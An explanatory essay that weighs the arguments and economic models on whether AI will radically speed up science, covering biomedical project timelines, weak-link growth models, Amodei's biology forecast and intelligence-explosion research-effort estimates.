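# Will AI overcome the bottlenecks in science? The case for and against a radical speed-up

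## The dispute and the terms it uses

Scientists read what others have found, form a hypothesis, design an experiment, run it, analyze the data and then try to convince their colleagues. Artificial intelligence can now do much of the work they do at a computer. How much science as a whole speeds up depends on its bottlenecks. A bottleneck is the step or input that currently limits how fast a whole process can go.

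In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. Some forecasters had expected the problem to remain unsolved until 2035, according to the Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). (Lean is a language in which a computer checks every step of an argument.) The Hindustan Times' *Biology Is Outsmarting Investors Betting Billions on AI Drugs* reported that investors put $5 billion that same month into Isomorphic Labs, a company that designs drugs with AI but has not yet tested one in humans. No one yet knows how much AI will shorten the time it takes to develop a new medicine.

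As of December 2026, AI proves famous theorems, writes software and carries out entire research projects that can be done wholly on a computer. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of AI work for every human working day, according to company figures cited in Nathan DeBardeleben's *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026). AI has achieved less in medicine. A few companies built around AI have taken drugs into late-stage patient trials, but the US Food and Drug Administration has not approved any of those drugs, according to Mint's *Silicon Valley promises AI will cure disease. Drugmaker CEOs aren't buying It*.

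### From an idea to a medicine

Insitro, a company that the computer scientist Daphne Koller founded in 2018 to find drugs with machine learning, is pursuing the idea that silencing a gene called IRS1 would treat MASH, a metabolic disease of the liver. It uses a short strand of RNA to switch the gene off. In *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025), Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues divide a biomedical project like this into nine tasks, from reading the literature to publication. Human trials and approval come after those tasks.

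The first tasks are reading, forming a hypothesis and designing the experiment. The main limit here is researchers' own time, and AI already saves a good deal of it. One system that Hebenstreit and colleagues cite wrote encyclopedia-style articles in eight minutes, while human editors report needing 10 to 40 hours. But researchers can't always learn from reading which part of the body a drug should target. Koller points out that AI is getting better at designing drugs, but most drugs that fail in trials do act on their intended target. They fail because researchers chose the wrong target, and for many diseases nobody knows the right one.

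The next step is ethical approval, which takes committees between 50 and 138 days on average, according to figures that Hebenstreit and colleagues collected. The experiment follows, and it is the only one of the nine tasks that they class as physical. Insitro tested its compound in mice, where one marker of scarring fell by 37 percent and one of liver injury by 68 percent. Such tests can take months because the animals need time to grow, fall ill and respond. Analysis is quicker, and AI has sped up parts of it further. Specialist facilities took 10 to 12 hours to find which genes differ in activity between two sets of samples, while an AI agent took five minutes.

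Most of the time it takes to publish a paper is spent waiting. In one study peer review took 17 weeks, although a reviewer spends only about six hours on each round. The average paper is published in a journal 199 days after it first appears as a preprint. But a drug company does not have to wait for a journal. Insitro, for example, presented its mouse results at a conference in June 2026 and expected to start its first human trial the same year.

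Phase 1 of those trials tests safety in a few people, phase 2 looks for signs of benefit, and phase 3 tests for benefit in many people. In each phase, the company has to find enough suitable patients and follow them until the drug has had time to work or fail. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that much of the slowness of trials comes from testing drugs that barely work, since only a huge study can distinguish a small benefit from chance. Finally, the company waits for a regulator to review the evidence. The mRNA vaccines for Covid won approval in nine months, and Amodei thinks two months might have been enough.

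Hebenstreit and colleagues asked eight senior biomedical researchers about projects they had led. The average project lasted 72 months, and 73 percent of that time went on "cognitive" rather than physical tasks. But the cognitive category covers everything except running the experiment, including the months spent waiting for reviewers to read a paper or a committee to process a form. Giving researchers more intelligence through AI would do little to shorten those waits unless the reviewers and committees also changed how they work.

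### What holds research back

The waits along this route have six kinds of cause. The most obvious is physical and biological time, because cells divide, enzymes react and tumors grow at their own rates. One of the eight researchers described an experiment that looked for an effect three months after an intervention, and better analysis would not have produced the answer in two months.

Another bottleneck is missing data. Amodei points out that particle physicists have plenty of ingenious theories but too few measurements to choose between them. Biology has enormous data sets, but they may record the wrong things. In *AI for Bio Doesn't Need More Data*, Alex Plesa (2026) gives the example of a white blood cell chasing bacteria. The best current method for studying the cell is to kill it and measure 20,000 variables once. Plesa argues that an instrument can be fast, leave the cell alive or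 measure many things together, but that no single instrument can do more than two of these. If he is right, more data of the existing kind will not explain how the cell steers. Amodei separately lists a related problem he calls intrinsic complexity, which is that some systems are chaotic and even a far more capable AI could predict them only slightly further ahead.

The next bottlenecks are laboratory capacity and money. DeBardeleben, who works at Los Alamos National Laboratory, imagines a search for a material that can survive an extreme environment. AI agents propose ten thousand compositions, and simulations cut these to forty. The program picks six to make, but the instrument needed to test them has time for only two. Making the proposals ten times cheaper would not change how many can be tested.

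Trials and many other studies also need human participants, and enough of them have to exist, agree to take part and turn up. Another of the eight researchers remarked that drawing blood from 200 people takes a definite amount of time. Rules and permissions, from ethics review to drug approval, are another bottleneck. DeBardeleben adds that an AI can draft a risk assessment, but a person or body with authority has to accept the remaining risk and answer for the outcome.

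The last cause is the scientific community's ability to absorb new tools and results. All eight researchers rated its capacity to take up new tools as at least a moderate limit, and six called it major or crucial. The sample is very small, but the researchers agreed on little else so completely. Results can also pile up. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts at once, and DeBardeleben observes that independent review and correction then become the slow part of the work.

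DeBardeleben himself raises an obvious objection to lists like this one. Choosing which ideas to test and validating them, or finding out whether they are true, both take reasoning, so capable AI should make both easier, along with everything else. He replies that a limit remains wherever a task needs something that reasoning cannot supply, such as a measurement nobody has made. That seems right, but it does not mean the limit is permanent, since people can build another instrument.

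### Fixed and movable, slow and few

A fixed constraint is a limit that more intelligence cannot change over the period in question. A movable constraint is one that better methods, more capacity or different rules could relax.

Koller gives an example of the first in the Observer's *Daphne Koller on Why Insitro Skipped Biotech's Shortcut* (2026): "You cannot make a cell grow faster by throwing more GPUs at it." GPUs are the chips that run AI. Checking mathematical proofs is an example of the second. Experts can take months or even years to understand a new result well enough to trust it, as Anthropic noted when describing its work on a machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The Lean community checked the 17-million-line Riemann proof in a day because it used computers.

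The words "over the period in question" matter in the first definition because Amodei expects many limits that are hard in the short run to soften later, as intelligence is applied to the limits themselves. Researchers might learn from cells in a dish what they now learn only from live animals, or physicists might build the bigger accelerator sooner. More chips won't make Koller's cell divide faster, but somebody may find a test that doesn't require it to divide. Insitro has a stake in something similar. In September 2025, Eli Lilly agreed to train models with the company on Lilly's own data, in the hope of needing fewer rounds of animal studies before choosing a drug candidate. A laboratory head planning next year's budget can sensibly treat the limits of mouse studies as fixed, but a forecaster looking fifteen years ahead should not assume they are. Much of the quarrel between optimists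 and skeptics comes from leaving the period unstated.

A second distinction is between two meanings of "faster": lower latency (the time one experiment takes) and higher throughput (the number of experiments a laboratory can complete in a given period). The cases that Hebenstreit and colleagues review include an automated chemistry system that handled 16 samples in parallel and finished 688 experiments in eight days. By hand, at half a day each, the same work would have taken 344 days, so throughput rose about fortyfold. But if all 16 places stayed busy around the clock, each experiment still took roughly four and a half hours, close to the half day a chemist would have needed. Nearly all of the gain came from running many experiments in parallel and operating around the clock.

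This matters whenever one experiment has to build on the last. Suppose a treatment takes three months to show its effect, and a team needs eight rounds of experiments, using the results of each to design the next. The project lasts two years whether the team runs one experiment per round or a thousand. Running more experiments per round or reasoning better about each result might let the team finish in five rounds instead of eight, but neither would shorten the three months. Amodei accepts that such delays set a minimum length for a project, and he bases his hopes on the number of projects that could run at once.

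### How fast is radical?

Radical transformation means scientific progress at about ten times the usual pace, or more. The number comes from Amodei's prediction that AI could deliver 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years. By contrast, Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drugmaker Novartis and sits on Anthropic's board, thinks AI could within a decade cut the average time to develop a drug from 12 years to about eight. He also hopes it could raise the share of drugs entering human trials that win approval from 8 to 12 percent, which would mean three approvals for every two now. The industry would welcome either change, but the two together fall far short of a tenfold speed-up.

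The multiple has to apply to the whole process. Running an analysis 120 times faster is useful, but it doesn't make the whole project 120 times faster, and Hebenstreit and colleagues rightly warn against confusing the two. The multiple also depends on what is counted. Amodei thinks largely in terms of major discoveries such as CRISPR, the gene-editing technique, and estimates that biology makes perhaps one a year. Someone else might count approved medicines or years of healthy life. Discoveries could reach ten times their old rate well before medicines did, and two honest observers could then disagree about whether the transformation had happened.

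### Today's AI and much stronger AI

This dispute involves two questions, what today's AI does to science and what a much stronger AI would do, and people often answer one with evidence about the other. Jeff Leiden, executive chairman of Vertex Pharmaceuticals, dismissed a technology leader's claim that AI would cure 90 percent of human disease within seven years. He told a Wall Street Journal reporter, whose article Mint republished, that Vertex had used roughly 50 AI companies to search its data on 10,000 compounds, and that none had produced a working drug. His experience is good evidence about the tools Vertex tried, but much weaker evidence about tools that do not exist yet.

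Amodei's claim is about the stronger kind. By "powerful AI" he means a system that is better than a Nobel laureate in most fields, runs in millions of copies at perhaps 10 to 100 times human speed, and can direct experiments and give instructions to people as well as answer questions. His description also includes proving unsolved theorems, which AI has already done. The period his prediction covers begins only once AI meets the rest of the description, so neither disappointing results today nor an impressive proof can show whether the prediction is right.

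Hebenstreit and colleagues separate the two questions better than most. From the studies available in 2025, they estimated that the AI of that time could roughly double the speed of both cognitive and physical tasks, and that future systems might speed up cognitive tasks 100 times and physical ones 25 times. Of their eight researchers, all seven who gave a view on experiment design thought the estimate for future systems was too high, and seven of the eight thought the same about carrying out experiments. Hebenstreit and colleagues assumed in both sets of estimates that scientists would keep using their present methods, so they left out the possibility that simulations might replace some experiments altogether, which is one of the main things the optimists are counting on.

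The science chapter of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, most consistently found that the AI of 2025 could propose more ideas than scientists could feasibly test. Experiments had still confirmed few AI discoveries. Models have improved a great deal since then, but testing may not have kept up.

### Three positions

Many people who run drug companies expect the constraints to hold. George Yancopoulos, chief scientific officer of Regeneron, does not believe that AI will cut the time it takes to make a drug from 15 years to five. He and executives at other companies give much the same reason, that human biology is too complicated and too little understood. Ruxandra Teslo (2026), in *Intelligence is not the main bottleneck*, emphasizes institutions instead, and predicts that regulation and clinical trials will limit medicine more than ever in the age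 of AI. She compares medicine with housing, which has grown more expensive even though the technology to build it better has existed for decades. She thinks the institutional constraints can be loosened, but only with political will.

Others expect AI to loosen the constraints within years. Amodei repeated in September 2026 that it should be possible to cure most human disease in about 5 to 10 years, and he thinks AI will do this by inventing new methods and measurements as well as by analyzing data. Reed Albergotti (2026), in *AI teaches a bitter biology lesson*, expects robots to keep laboratories running day and night, so that experiments that are now too slow or expensive become routine.

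DeBardeleben thinks the answer depends on the field. In his view, mathematics and algorithm design are moving first because both the search and the decisive check can be done on a computer, while sciences that rely on rare observations or large facilities will change later and less evenly. He wants each organization to ask which part of its work already produces more than the next part can handle, and he expects the answer to differ even between programs in the same laboratory. In *Can Academic Science Keep Up with the AI Frontier?* (2026), the research group MIT FutureTech says it thinks the laboratory leaders are right about the direction of the change but is unsure about its size.

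## Models in which the slowest step sets the pace

Much of the case that science will stay slow is arithmetic about what happens when some steps get far faster and others do not. The simplest version concerns a single project. Hebenstreit and colleagues estimate its length with this formula:

total time = (compressible time ÷ acceleration factor) + non-compressible time

Compressible time is the part of a project's duration that AI or automation can shorten, and the acceleration factor is how many times faster that part goes. Non-compressible time is the part they can't shorten because biology sets its length, such as the weeks an animal takes to grow or a tumor takes to develop.

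### A three-year project

Their example is an imaginary 36-month project, about as long as a PhD. Cognitive work takes 24 months and laboratory work takes 12, but three of those 12 are spent waiting on biological processes that nothing can speed up. If AI makes everything else twice as fast, the project takes 12 + 4.5 + 3 = 19.5 months. If it makes cognitive work 100 times faster and the other nine months of laboratory work 25 times faster, the project takes 0.24 + 0.36 + 3 = 3.6 months, a tenth of the original time. The table gives the length in months for each combination.

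| | Laboratory work at its old speed | Laboratory work 2x faster | Laboratory work 25x faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive work at its old speed | 36.0 | 31.5 | 27.4 |
| Cognitive work 2x faster | 24.0 | 19.5 | 15.4 |
| Cognitive work 100x faster | 12.2 | 7.7 | 3.6 |

A superb AI would cut the project to about a year if the laboratory did not improve. Superb robots alone would save less than nine months, because cognitive work takes up two thirds of the time. Only the two together would make the project ten times faster.

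The three fixed months take up a twelfth of the original project and five sixths of the fastest version. Making all the other work instantaneous would save only about 18 more days. However much that work speeds up, the project can't become more than 12 times faster.

The speed-up factors are the least reliable part of the model. Hebenstreit and colleagues searched five years of literature, up to March 2025, and took 20 figures from 16 publications. Most fell into two clusters. The lower cluster contains speed-ups of less than three times. Consultants with AI worked 1.3 times faster, professional writers worked 1.7 times faster, and a robotic system made 20 chemical compounds in 72 hours, while chemists needed 120. The upper cluster starts at about 10 times for laboratory work and 50 times for cognitive work. It includes BioResearcher, an AI system that completed computational studies in about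 eight hours instead of 7 to 14 weeks. Hebenstreit and colleagues used the lower cluster to choose the factor of 2 for the AI of 2025, and the upper cluster to choose the factors of 100 and 25 for future systems.

They call the higher factors conservative, and they are, compared with the published claims. But many of those claims describe one task under good conditions. A company that rents out automated laboratories, in which robots run the experiments, says it can produce publishable data 90 times faster, in 24 hours instead of three months. By its own figures, its customers publish only twice as fast. A team that used such a laboratory to engineer proteins took six months, including shipping delays, to do a job that would otherwise take 6 to 12. The team thought that continuous operation could have cut the time to one or two weeks. The factor of 25 is close to the speed-up the team thought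 possible, but the speed-up it actually achieved fits the lower cluster.

The formula also treats all 24 cognitive months as compressible, although they include waits for ethics committees and journals. If six of those months did not shrink, the project would take 9.5 months instead of 3.6.

Hebenstreit and colleagues deliberately left out the possibilities that simulations might replace some experiments and that AI might choose experiments so well that a project needs fewer of them. They argue that such changes are hard to predict or quantify, and that a narrower estimate is more robust. This is reasonable for the next few years, but fixed waits take up nearly all of the fastest project's time, so only the excluded changes could speed it up much further.

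The eight researchers who judged these estimates had each led or coordinated a study published in a prominent journal, such as *Nature* or *Immunity*, between 2020 and 2025. Hebenstreit and colleagues showed them the published speed-ups, then asked whether factors of 100 and 25 were plausible for their own project. Although one would expect those numbers to pull the answers upward, seven of the eight thought the factor too high for generating hypotheses, and they answered similarly about designing and running experiments. They found large speed-ups more plausible for paperwork, with four of seven accepting a hundredfold speed-up for ethics approval and four of eight for writing the manuscript.

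These were opinions about an AI that nobody had seen. The doubts about hypotheses presumably concern how capable the AI would be, and AI's progress in mathematics since then is a reason to take them less seriously. Mathematical results such as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis don't address the doubts about running experiments, because those concern how long experiments take.

### Weak links

Economists have built the same idea into models of growth. A weak link is an essential task whose slow improvement holds back output however good the other tasks become. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2026) gives the example of computers, which invert matrices very quickly while people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. The US economy went on growing at about 2 percent a year after 1970, even as computing power became 100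 million times cheaper. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) asks what someone in 1970 would have predicted if told of that fall in price, and a natural guess would have been that workers would become obsolete and the economy unrecognizable.

How much a weak link matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If it is above 1, plenty of one input can make up for a shortage of another. If it is below 1, the scarce input limits output, which stays finite even with an infinite supply of the others.

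Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use an elasticity of 0.3 between an economy's tasks. Before simulating the future, they ask how much total output would rise if AI became infinitely productive at some tasks while the people and machines working on all the others stayed as they were.

Call the output of AI's tasks X and the output of the remaining tasks Z, each in units that reflect its importance. Total output Y is then

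Y = (X^r + Z^r)^(1/r), where elasticity = 1/(1 − r)

An elasticity below 1 makes r negative. Let s be the share of total costs that goes to AI's tasks before the change. In a competitive market s equals X^r ÷ Y^r, which leaves Z^r = (1 − s) × Y^r for everything else. Now let X grow without limit. Because r is negative, X^r shrinks to zero and total output becomes simply Z. Taking the last equation to the power 1/r shows that Z is (1 − s)^(1/r) times the old output, so

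gain = (1 − s)^(1/r)

For tasks that account for 90 percent of costs, an elasticity of 0.5 gives an r of −1 and a gain of 0.1^(−1), or tenfold. An elasticity of 0.25 gives an r of −3 and a gain of 0.1^(−1/3), or only about 2.2-fold. The table adds two examples from Jones and Tonetti, who put software at about 2 percent of GDP and all cognitive labor at about a third.

| Share of costs that AI takes over | Elasticity 0.25 | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 0.75 |
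|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent (software) | 1.007x | 1.02x | 1.06x |
| One third (all cognitive labor) | 1.14x | 1.5x | 3.4x |
| 90 percent | 2.2x | 10x | 1,000x |

At their own value of 0.3, infinitely productive AI in all cognitive work would raise output by less than a fifth.

The formula for project time is a special case of this one. At an elasticity of 0.5, the equation adds reciprocals, which is also how the durations of successive steps combine into an overall speed. Removing 90 percent of a project's time makes it run ten times faster, as in the table. An elasticity below 0.5 therefore makes weak links more damaging than they are in a single project.

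These gains depend heavily, however, on the assumption that nothing else changes. Research teams that finish an analysis early move on to the next step. If all the workers AI replaced could move to the remaining tasks, and those tasks needed only workers, the tenfold gain would become hundredfold and the 2.2-fold gain about 22-fold. In science, moving workers would help wherever a shortage of people causes the delay. An analyst can learn to look after mice, but extra staff won't make the mice fall ill sooner or free up time on an overbooked instrument.

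### What happens over time

In the full model, automation spreads from task to task. Either people or machines can do each task, and firms choose whichever is cheaper. Machines improve faster than people do, by at least 3.6 percentage points a year in American private business since 1950, so they gradually take over more of the work. Firms switch to machines when the two cost the same, so the gain comes only afterward, as the task starts to improve at the pace of machines.

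Jones and Tonetti consider what would have happened if firms had automated no further tasks after 1950, but the machines already in use had kept improving as fast as they really did. By their estimate, private business would have lost at least 87 percent of its productivity growth up to 2023, because the tasks left to people would have held back everything else.

In the model, society spends a fixed share of its output on research. New ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. But ideas also get harder to find. With the values that Jones and Tonetti chose, research spending has to rise eightfold each time the stock of ideas doubles to keep that stock growing at the same rate. Because the same output serves as both goods and research, automating the production of goods also automates the production of ideas. This keeps the model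 simple, but it leaves out delays such as the three months a mouse needs to fall ill. The model's results are about income growth and bear only indirectly on the pace of biology.

Jones and Tonetti fitted the model to American history, including the share of tasks that machines perform, which they estimated at a third in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. They then projected growth under two assumptions. In the first, AI continues the historical pattern of private business. In the second, the productivity of machines throughout the economy grows 9.5 percentage points a year faster than that of people, as it has in the computer industry.

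In the draft of March 29, 2026, growth in the first case rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075. People in 2060 are 13 percent richer than they would be at constant growth. In the second case, growth starts at 4.2 percent, passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite, mathematically speaking, before 2060, unless some essential tasks always require people.

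The numbers have changed between versions, as the draft warns they might. The 13 percent figure was 19 percent in the January version by Jones and Tonetti and 15 percent in Jones's slides from May. The same slides raised growth in the fast case to 13 percent in 2040. The revisions have changed the fast case considerably, but growth in the slow case remains slow.

Jones and Tonetti also modeled three long-run outcomes: machines eventually do everything, people keep 3 percent of tasks forever, or the human share shrinks toward zero without ever reaching it. In the slow case, where automation keeps to its historical pace, the three paths look the same for the next 75 years, so whether AI can ever do every task makes almost no difference to anyone now alive.

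### What the slow result depends on

Jones and Tonetti give two reasons for using an elasticity of 0.3. The first is a large literature on how easily capital replaces labor, which almost always finds values below 1. One review argued for an average of 0.3, while more recent papers found 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. These figures include the effect of firms automating more tasks as prices change, so the elasticity between the tasks themselves should be lower. The second reason is that the share of business income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3 percent in the late 1990s to 3 percent, even though a chip now holds 50 million times more transistors than in the 1970s. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms would probably have spent a growing share of their money on it.

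Both are good reasons to choose a number below 1 for the economy as a whole, but they are weaker evidence about research. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), other models of AI-driven growth set the elasticity between tasks at 0.5 to 0.67. Estimates of how well computing power can replace researchers' labor range from not at all to easily. In the example where AI takes over 90 percent of costs, moving from 0.5 to 0.67 raises the gain from tenfold to about a hundredfold. Nobody has measured the elasticity for science well enough to choose between those two answers.

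The pace of automation is also uncertain. Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT list 100 or more essential tasks in an industry and estimate how far machines had taken over each one in each decade. In their January draft, they called this the weak link in the results. When they halved the resulting rate of automation as a check, most of their historical finding disappeared. The minimum lead of machines over people in private business fell from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

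One of their formulas makes it possible to compare the two uncertainties. It measures how strongly ideas and automation feed each other:

feedback ≈ (human improvement + automation rate ÷ (1 − elasticity)) ÷ economic growth

The automation rate here is the share of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. If the feedback is below 1, growth eventually settles at a steady rate, and if it is above 1, growth explodes. The historical case gives (0.5 + 1.7 ÷ 0.7) ÷ 3, which is almost exactly 1. An elasticity of 0.5 would raise the result to 1.3, so growth would explode even in the historical case, though perhaps not for a long time. An elasticity of 0.2 would lower it to about 0.9. At the computer industry's automation rate of about 4 percent a year, the result is at least 1.5 whatever the elasticity. The elasticity can therefore determine whether growth ever explodes if automation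 keeps to its historical pace, but it affects only how long the explosion takes if automation is as fast everywhere as it has been in computing.

Critics have mostly objected to how the model treats AI and the pace of automation. Coey (2026), responding to the January draft in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, found the model very reasonable as an account of the past but objected that nothing in it is specific to AI. A new idea in the model improves every task according to a fixed pattern, whereas real companies would aim their research at whichever task was holding them back. The model has no AI that improves AI, because it does not distinguish ideas about AI from other ideas. It also has no digital workers, which companies could multiply through investment and which would directly relieve the shortage of human labor. Coey also doubts that numbers estimated from past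 decades, such as how readily research spending turns into ideas, will stay the same once AI is doing the research.

Coey did not dispute the elasticity, and admitted that suggesting extensions is far easier than building them. The computer-industry case in the March draft partly addresses the objection about speed, but not the first objection, because research still can't concentrate on the bottleneck. That first objection is the most important of the four for science, since a laboratory that finds mice too slow has a strong reason to look for something faster.

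Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (July 2026) gives the draft's elasticity as 0.2, even lower than before, but argues that the figure stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labor. It predicts robots that can do general work as well as a typical person by around the end of this decade, whereas the slow case implies the 2040s or later. It therefore expects growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040. It also notes that the model's data end between 2017 and 2023, before most of the recent progress in AI.

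The feedback formula supports this emphasis on pace, and in the model a machine that could do every task would remove the constraint. The prediction about robots is much less certain. Even if it came true, robots would relieve only a shortage of labor, and other limits, such as energy, would remain according to the post itself. Robots could also dose mice at any hour, but the disease being studied would still take just as long to develop.

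Other economists' models allow faster growth even with bottlenecks. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes one by Davidson and colleagues, in which innovations in one field lead to innovations in others. Growth in that model can become explosive if automation advances fast enough. The weak-link argument is therefore compatible with a radical speed-up, but not with one that comes merely from making AI better at the tasks where it already excels.

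### Science as a search

None of these models describes what scientists use AI for. In *AI in Science*, a National Bureau of Economic Research chapter, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) treat discovery as a search through combinations of existing ideas. Twenty ideas can combine in more than a million ways, and each additional idea doubles the number. A team can examine only a tiny fraction of these combinations, and AI helps by picking out the promising ones. In drug discovery, for example, it can propose molecules that might bind to a faulty protein.

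The chapter divides research into generating questions, generating ideas, designing experiments and testing. Agrawal and colleagues multiply the productivities of these stages to get the productivity of science as a whole. This fits poorly with their own warning that experiments and clinical trials may hold back output for a long time. If design became ten times more productive and testing stayed the same, their formula would still give a tenfold rise in overall productivity, while a weak-link model would give a much smaller one. The formula has no upper limit, except that some of its terms are probabilities, which cannot exceed 1. Even so, their expectations are modest, and they would call a rise in economic growth from 2 to 4 percent a year transformational.

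Agrawal and colleagues also assume that human judgment will remain indispensable for perhaps ten years, especially where data are scarce. Someone has to notice which anomalies are worth questioning and which few combinations are worth attention. They accept that AI might eventually acquire this ability, so their assumption is about timing, and they support it more with philosophy than with measurement. Even if they are right, judgment need not be what slows research down. A scientist may choose an experiment in an afternoon and then need three months to run it. Most of the eight researchers Hebenstreit and colleagues consulted rated the need for human strategic direction as a minor or insignificant limit on speed.

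## The argument that AI will loosen its own constraints

If fixed waits limit how much any AI can speed up a project, Amodei's case for radical transformation depends on powerful AI finding ways around some of those waits.

### Amodei's case for biology

He starts by rejecting two extremes. The first view, that a superior intelligence would transform the world in seconds or days, ignores how long it takes to build hardware and run experiments. The second is that data and social factors limit progress so tightly that better-than-human intelligence would add very little. For the cases in between, he borrows an idea from economics. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from hiring another pilot. Similarly, the "returns to intelligence" on a task are what someone gains by adding intelligence while everything else stays the same. These returns are high when good ideas are scarce,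 but adding intelligence helps little when something else is in short supply.

His argument about biology then runs roughly as follows:

1. A few major discoveries drive more than half of the progress in biology. Most are tools for measuring living things or intervening in them, such as genome sequencing and CRISPR.
2. Returns to intelligence are high for these discoveries, so many more talented researchers could make them at least ten times as often.
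3. Powerful AI would do all the work of those researchers.
4. Everything else in biology and medicine mostly follows from these discoveries.
5. The remaining delays are short enough, and enough projects can run at once, for the gains to arrive within a decade.

Therefore, biology would make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years.

Amodei supports the claim about high returns with four observations. A tiny number of researchers make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests that the discoveries depend on skill rather than luck or lengthy searching. Many discoveries could have come years earlier. For example, biologists had known since the 1980s of CRISPR, a part of the immune system of bacteria, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. Successful projects have often been cheap afterthoughts rather than massively funded efforts. And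 many of the discoveries, perhaps most, do not depend on one another, so researchers could pursue them at the same time.

The CRISPR example is the best of these, because the field does seem to have been missing an idea. The repeated success of a few people is weaker evidence, since an early success also brings money, equipment and good students. Amodei also mentions that the inventor of mRNA vaccines struggled for years to win support from other scientists. In that case somebody already had the idea but others were unwilling to back it, and a million more brilliant researchers might have met the same resistance.

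Amodei is open to the possibility of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very skeptical of 100 years in one. These views are consistent, even though 1,000 years in ten averages 100 a year, if the obstacle is a delay at the start. Suppose each major project needs four years of experiments that must be done in sequence. No project would finish in the first year, however many were running, but a thousand could all finish in the fourth. Amodei also expects AI to build better AI, but he thinks this will matter less to science than people imagine, because returns to intelligence fall as other factors limit progress.

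He pictures a century of progress by extending existing trends. Deaths from cancer have fallen by about 2 percent a year for decades, and he suggests that a reduction of 95 percent or more is possible. At 2 percent a year, death rates would fall by 64 percent in 50 years and 87 percent in a century. Reaching 95 percent would therefore take either more than a century of ordinary progress or treatments that beat the trend.

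### From research effort to technology

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, reach a similar conclusion by counting research effort instead of discoveries. Their argument covers technology as a whole, and their timeline starts when AI contributes as much to research as all human researchers combined.

According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the cost of running a model of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year, while the computing power available for running models grew about 2.5-fold. Together, these trends would allow the number of AI researchers to grow 25-fold a year, compared with about 4 percent a year for human research effort. In the paper's conservative scenario, the computing power used to train models stops growing and the other trends slow down, but AI research effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten-millionfold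 over a decade.

To turn effort into technology, MacAskill and Moorhouse use a standard formula from growth economics:

growth of technology = constant × effort^0.75 ÷ technology^2.4

The power of 0.75 accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work, so a hundredfold increase in effort speeds up progress only about thirtyfold. Dividing by the level of technology accounts for researchers finding the easiest ideas first. Since 1930 the effective number of researchers has grown about twentyfold, while technology has advanced at a roughly constant rate.

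Under this formula, a tenfold pace requires about 21.5 times as much effort at the start. Effort then has to grow by 40 percent a year, or another 29-fold over ten years, to keep up that pace as ideas become harder to find. A century of progress in a decade therefore takes about 620 times today's effort. Effort grows far more than that in the conservative scenario, enough for over 300 years of progress.

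*Making AI Inevitable* (2025) points out that the innovations needed to overcome bottlenecks are becoming more expensive in fields from chips to cancer research, which the formula already allows for. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) expects that the growing difficulty of research may slow progress only slightly once enough AIs are doing research, but limits this conclusion to the cognitive part of the work. Whether experiments also get faster with more computing power depends on the field.

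MacAskill and Moorhouse recognize that thinking alone is not research. They therefore split effort into two inputs:

effort = thinking^0.7 × (physical labor and equipment)^0.3

MacAskill and Moorhouse chose 0.7 because labor accounts for about 70 percent of American spending on research and development. If laboratories stay at their present size, the amount of thinking has to increase almost 10,000-fold, instead of 620-fold, to produce a century of progress in a decade. That is still only a thousandth of the increase in the conservative scenario, so they conclude that a century in a decade, or far more, is more likely than not.

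### If thinking cannot replace experiments

This formula sets the elasticity of substitution at exactly 1, so enough thinking can always make up for a shortage of laboratories. Economists usually find values below 1 for labor and capital, and at those values more thinking could not always make up for the shortage.

The research group Epoch AI raised this objection to a related claim, that AI could rapidly improve itself through better software alone. Epoch argued that if experiments and insight complement each other, progress accelerates only until the computing power for experiments runs short. It took an elasticity of 0.7 from a study of American manufacturing and thought even that was low enough for the acceleration to fade, but admitted that nobody had a good estimate for AI research. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes Epoch's argument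 and replies to it.

The same objection applies to MacAskill and Moorhouse, and their own numbers show how much it matters. In their model, technology normally grows by 1.25 percent a year. If research effort rose to E times its present level and stayed there for ten years, the formula for technology would give

years of progress = ln(1 + 0.3 × E^0.75) ÷ 0.03

If thinking is unlimited and laboratories do not grow, E cannot exceed 0.3^(1/r), where r = 1 − 1/elasticity. The table gives the resulting years of progress in a decade with present laboratory capacity and with ten times that capacity from the start.

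| Elasticity between thinking and physical work | Laboratories as they are | Ten times the laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18 years | 55 years |
| 0.7 | 41 years | 90 years |
| 0.8 | 83 years | 138 years |
| 0.9 | 231 years | 288 years |
| 1 | No limit | No limit |

At Epoch's figure of 0.7, even unlimited thinking would produce less than half a century of progress with today's laboratories. With ten times as many laboratories, it would produce close to a full century. The argument therefore still stands despite the objection, but the result depends on how fast laboratories can grow. These figures favor the optimists because they include the amount of equipment and physical labor but not how long each experiment takes.

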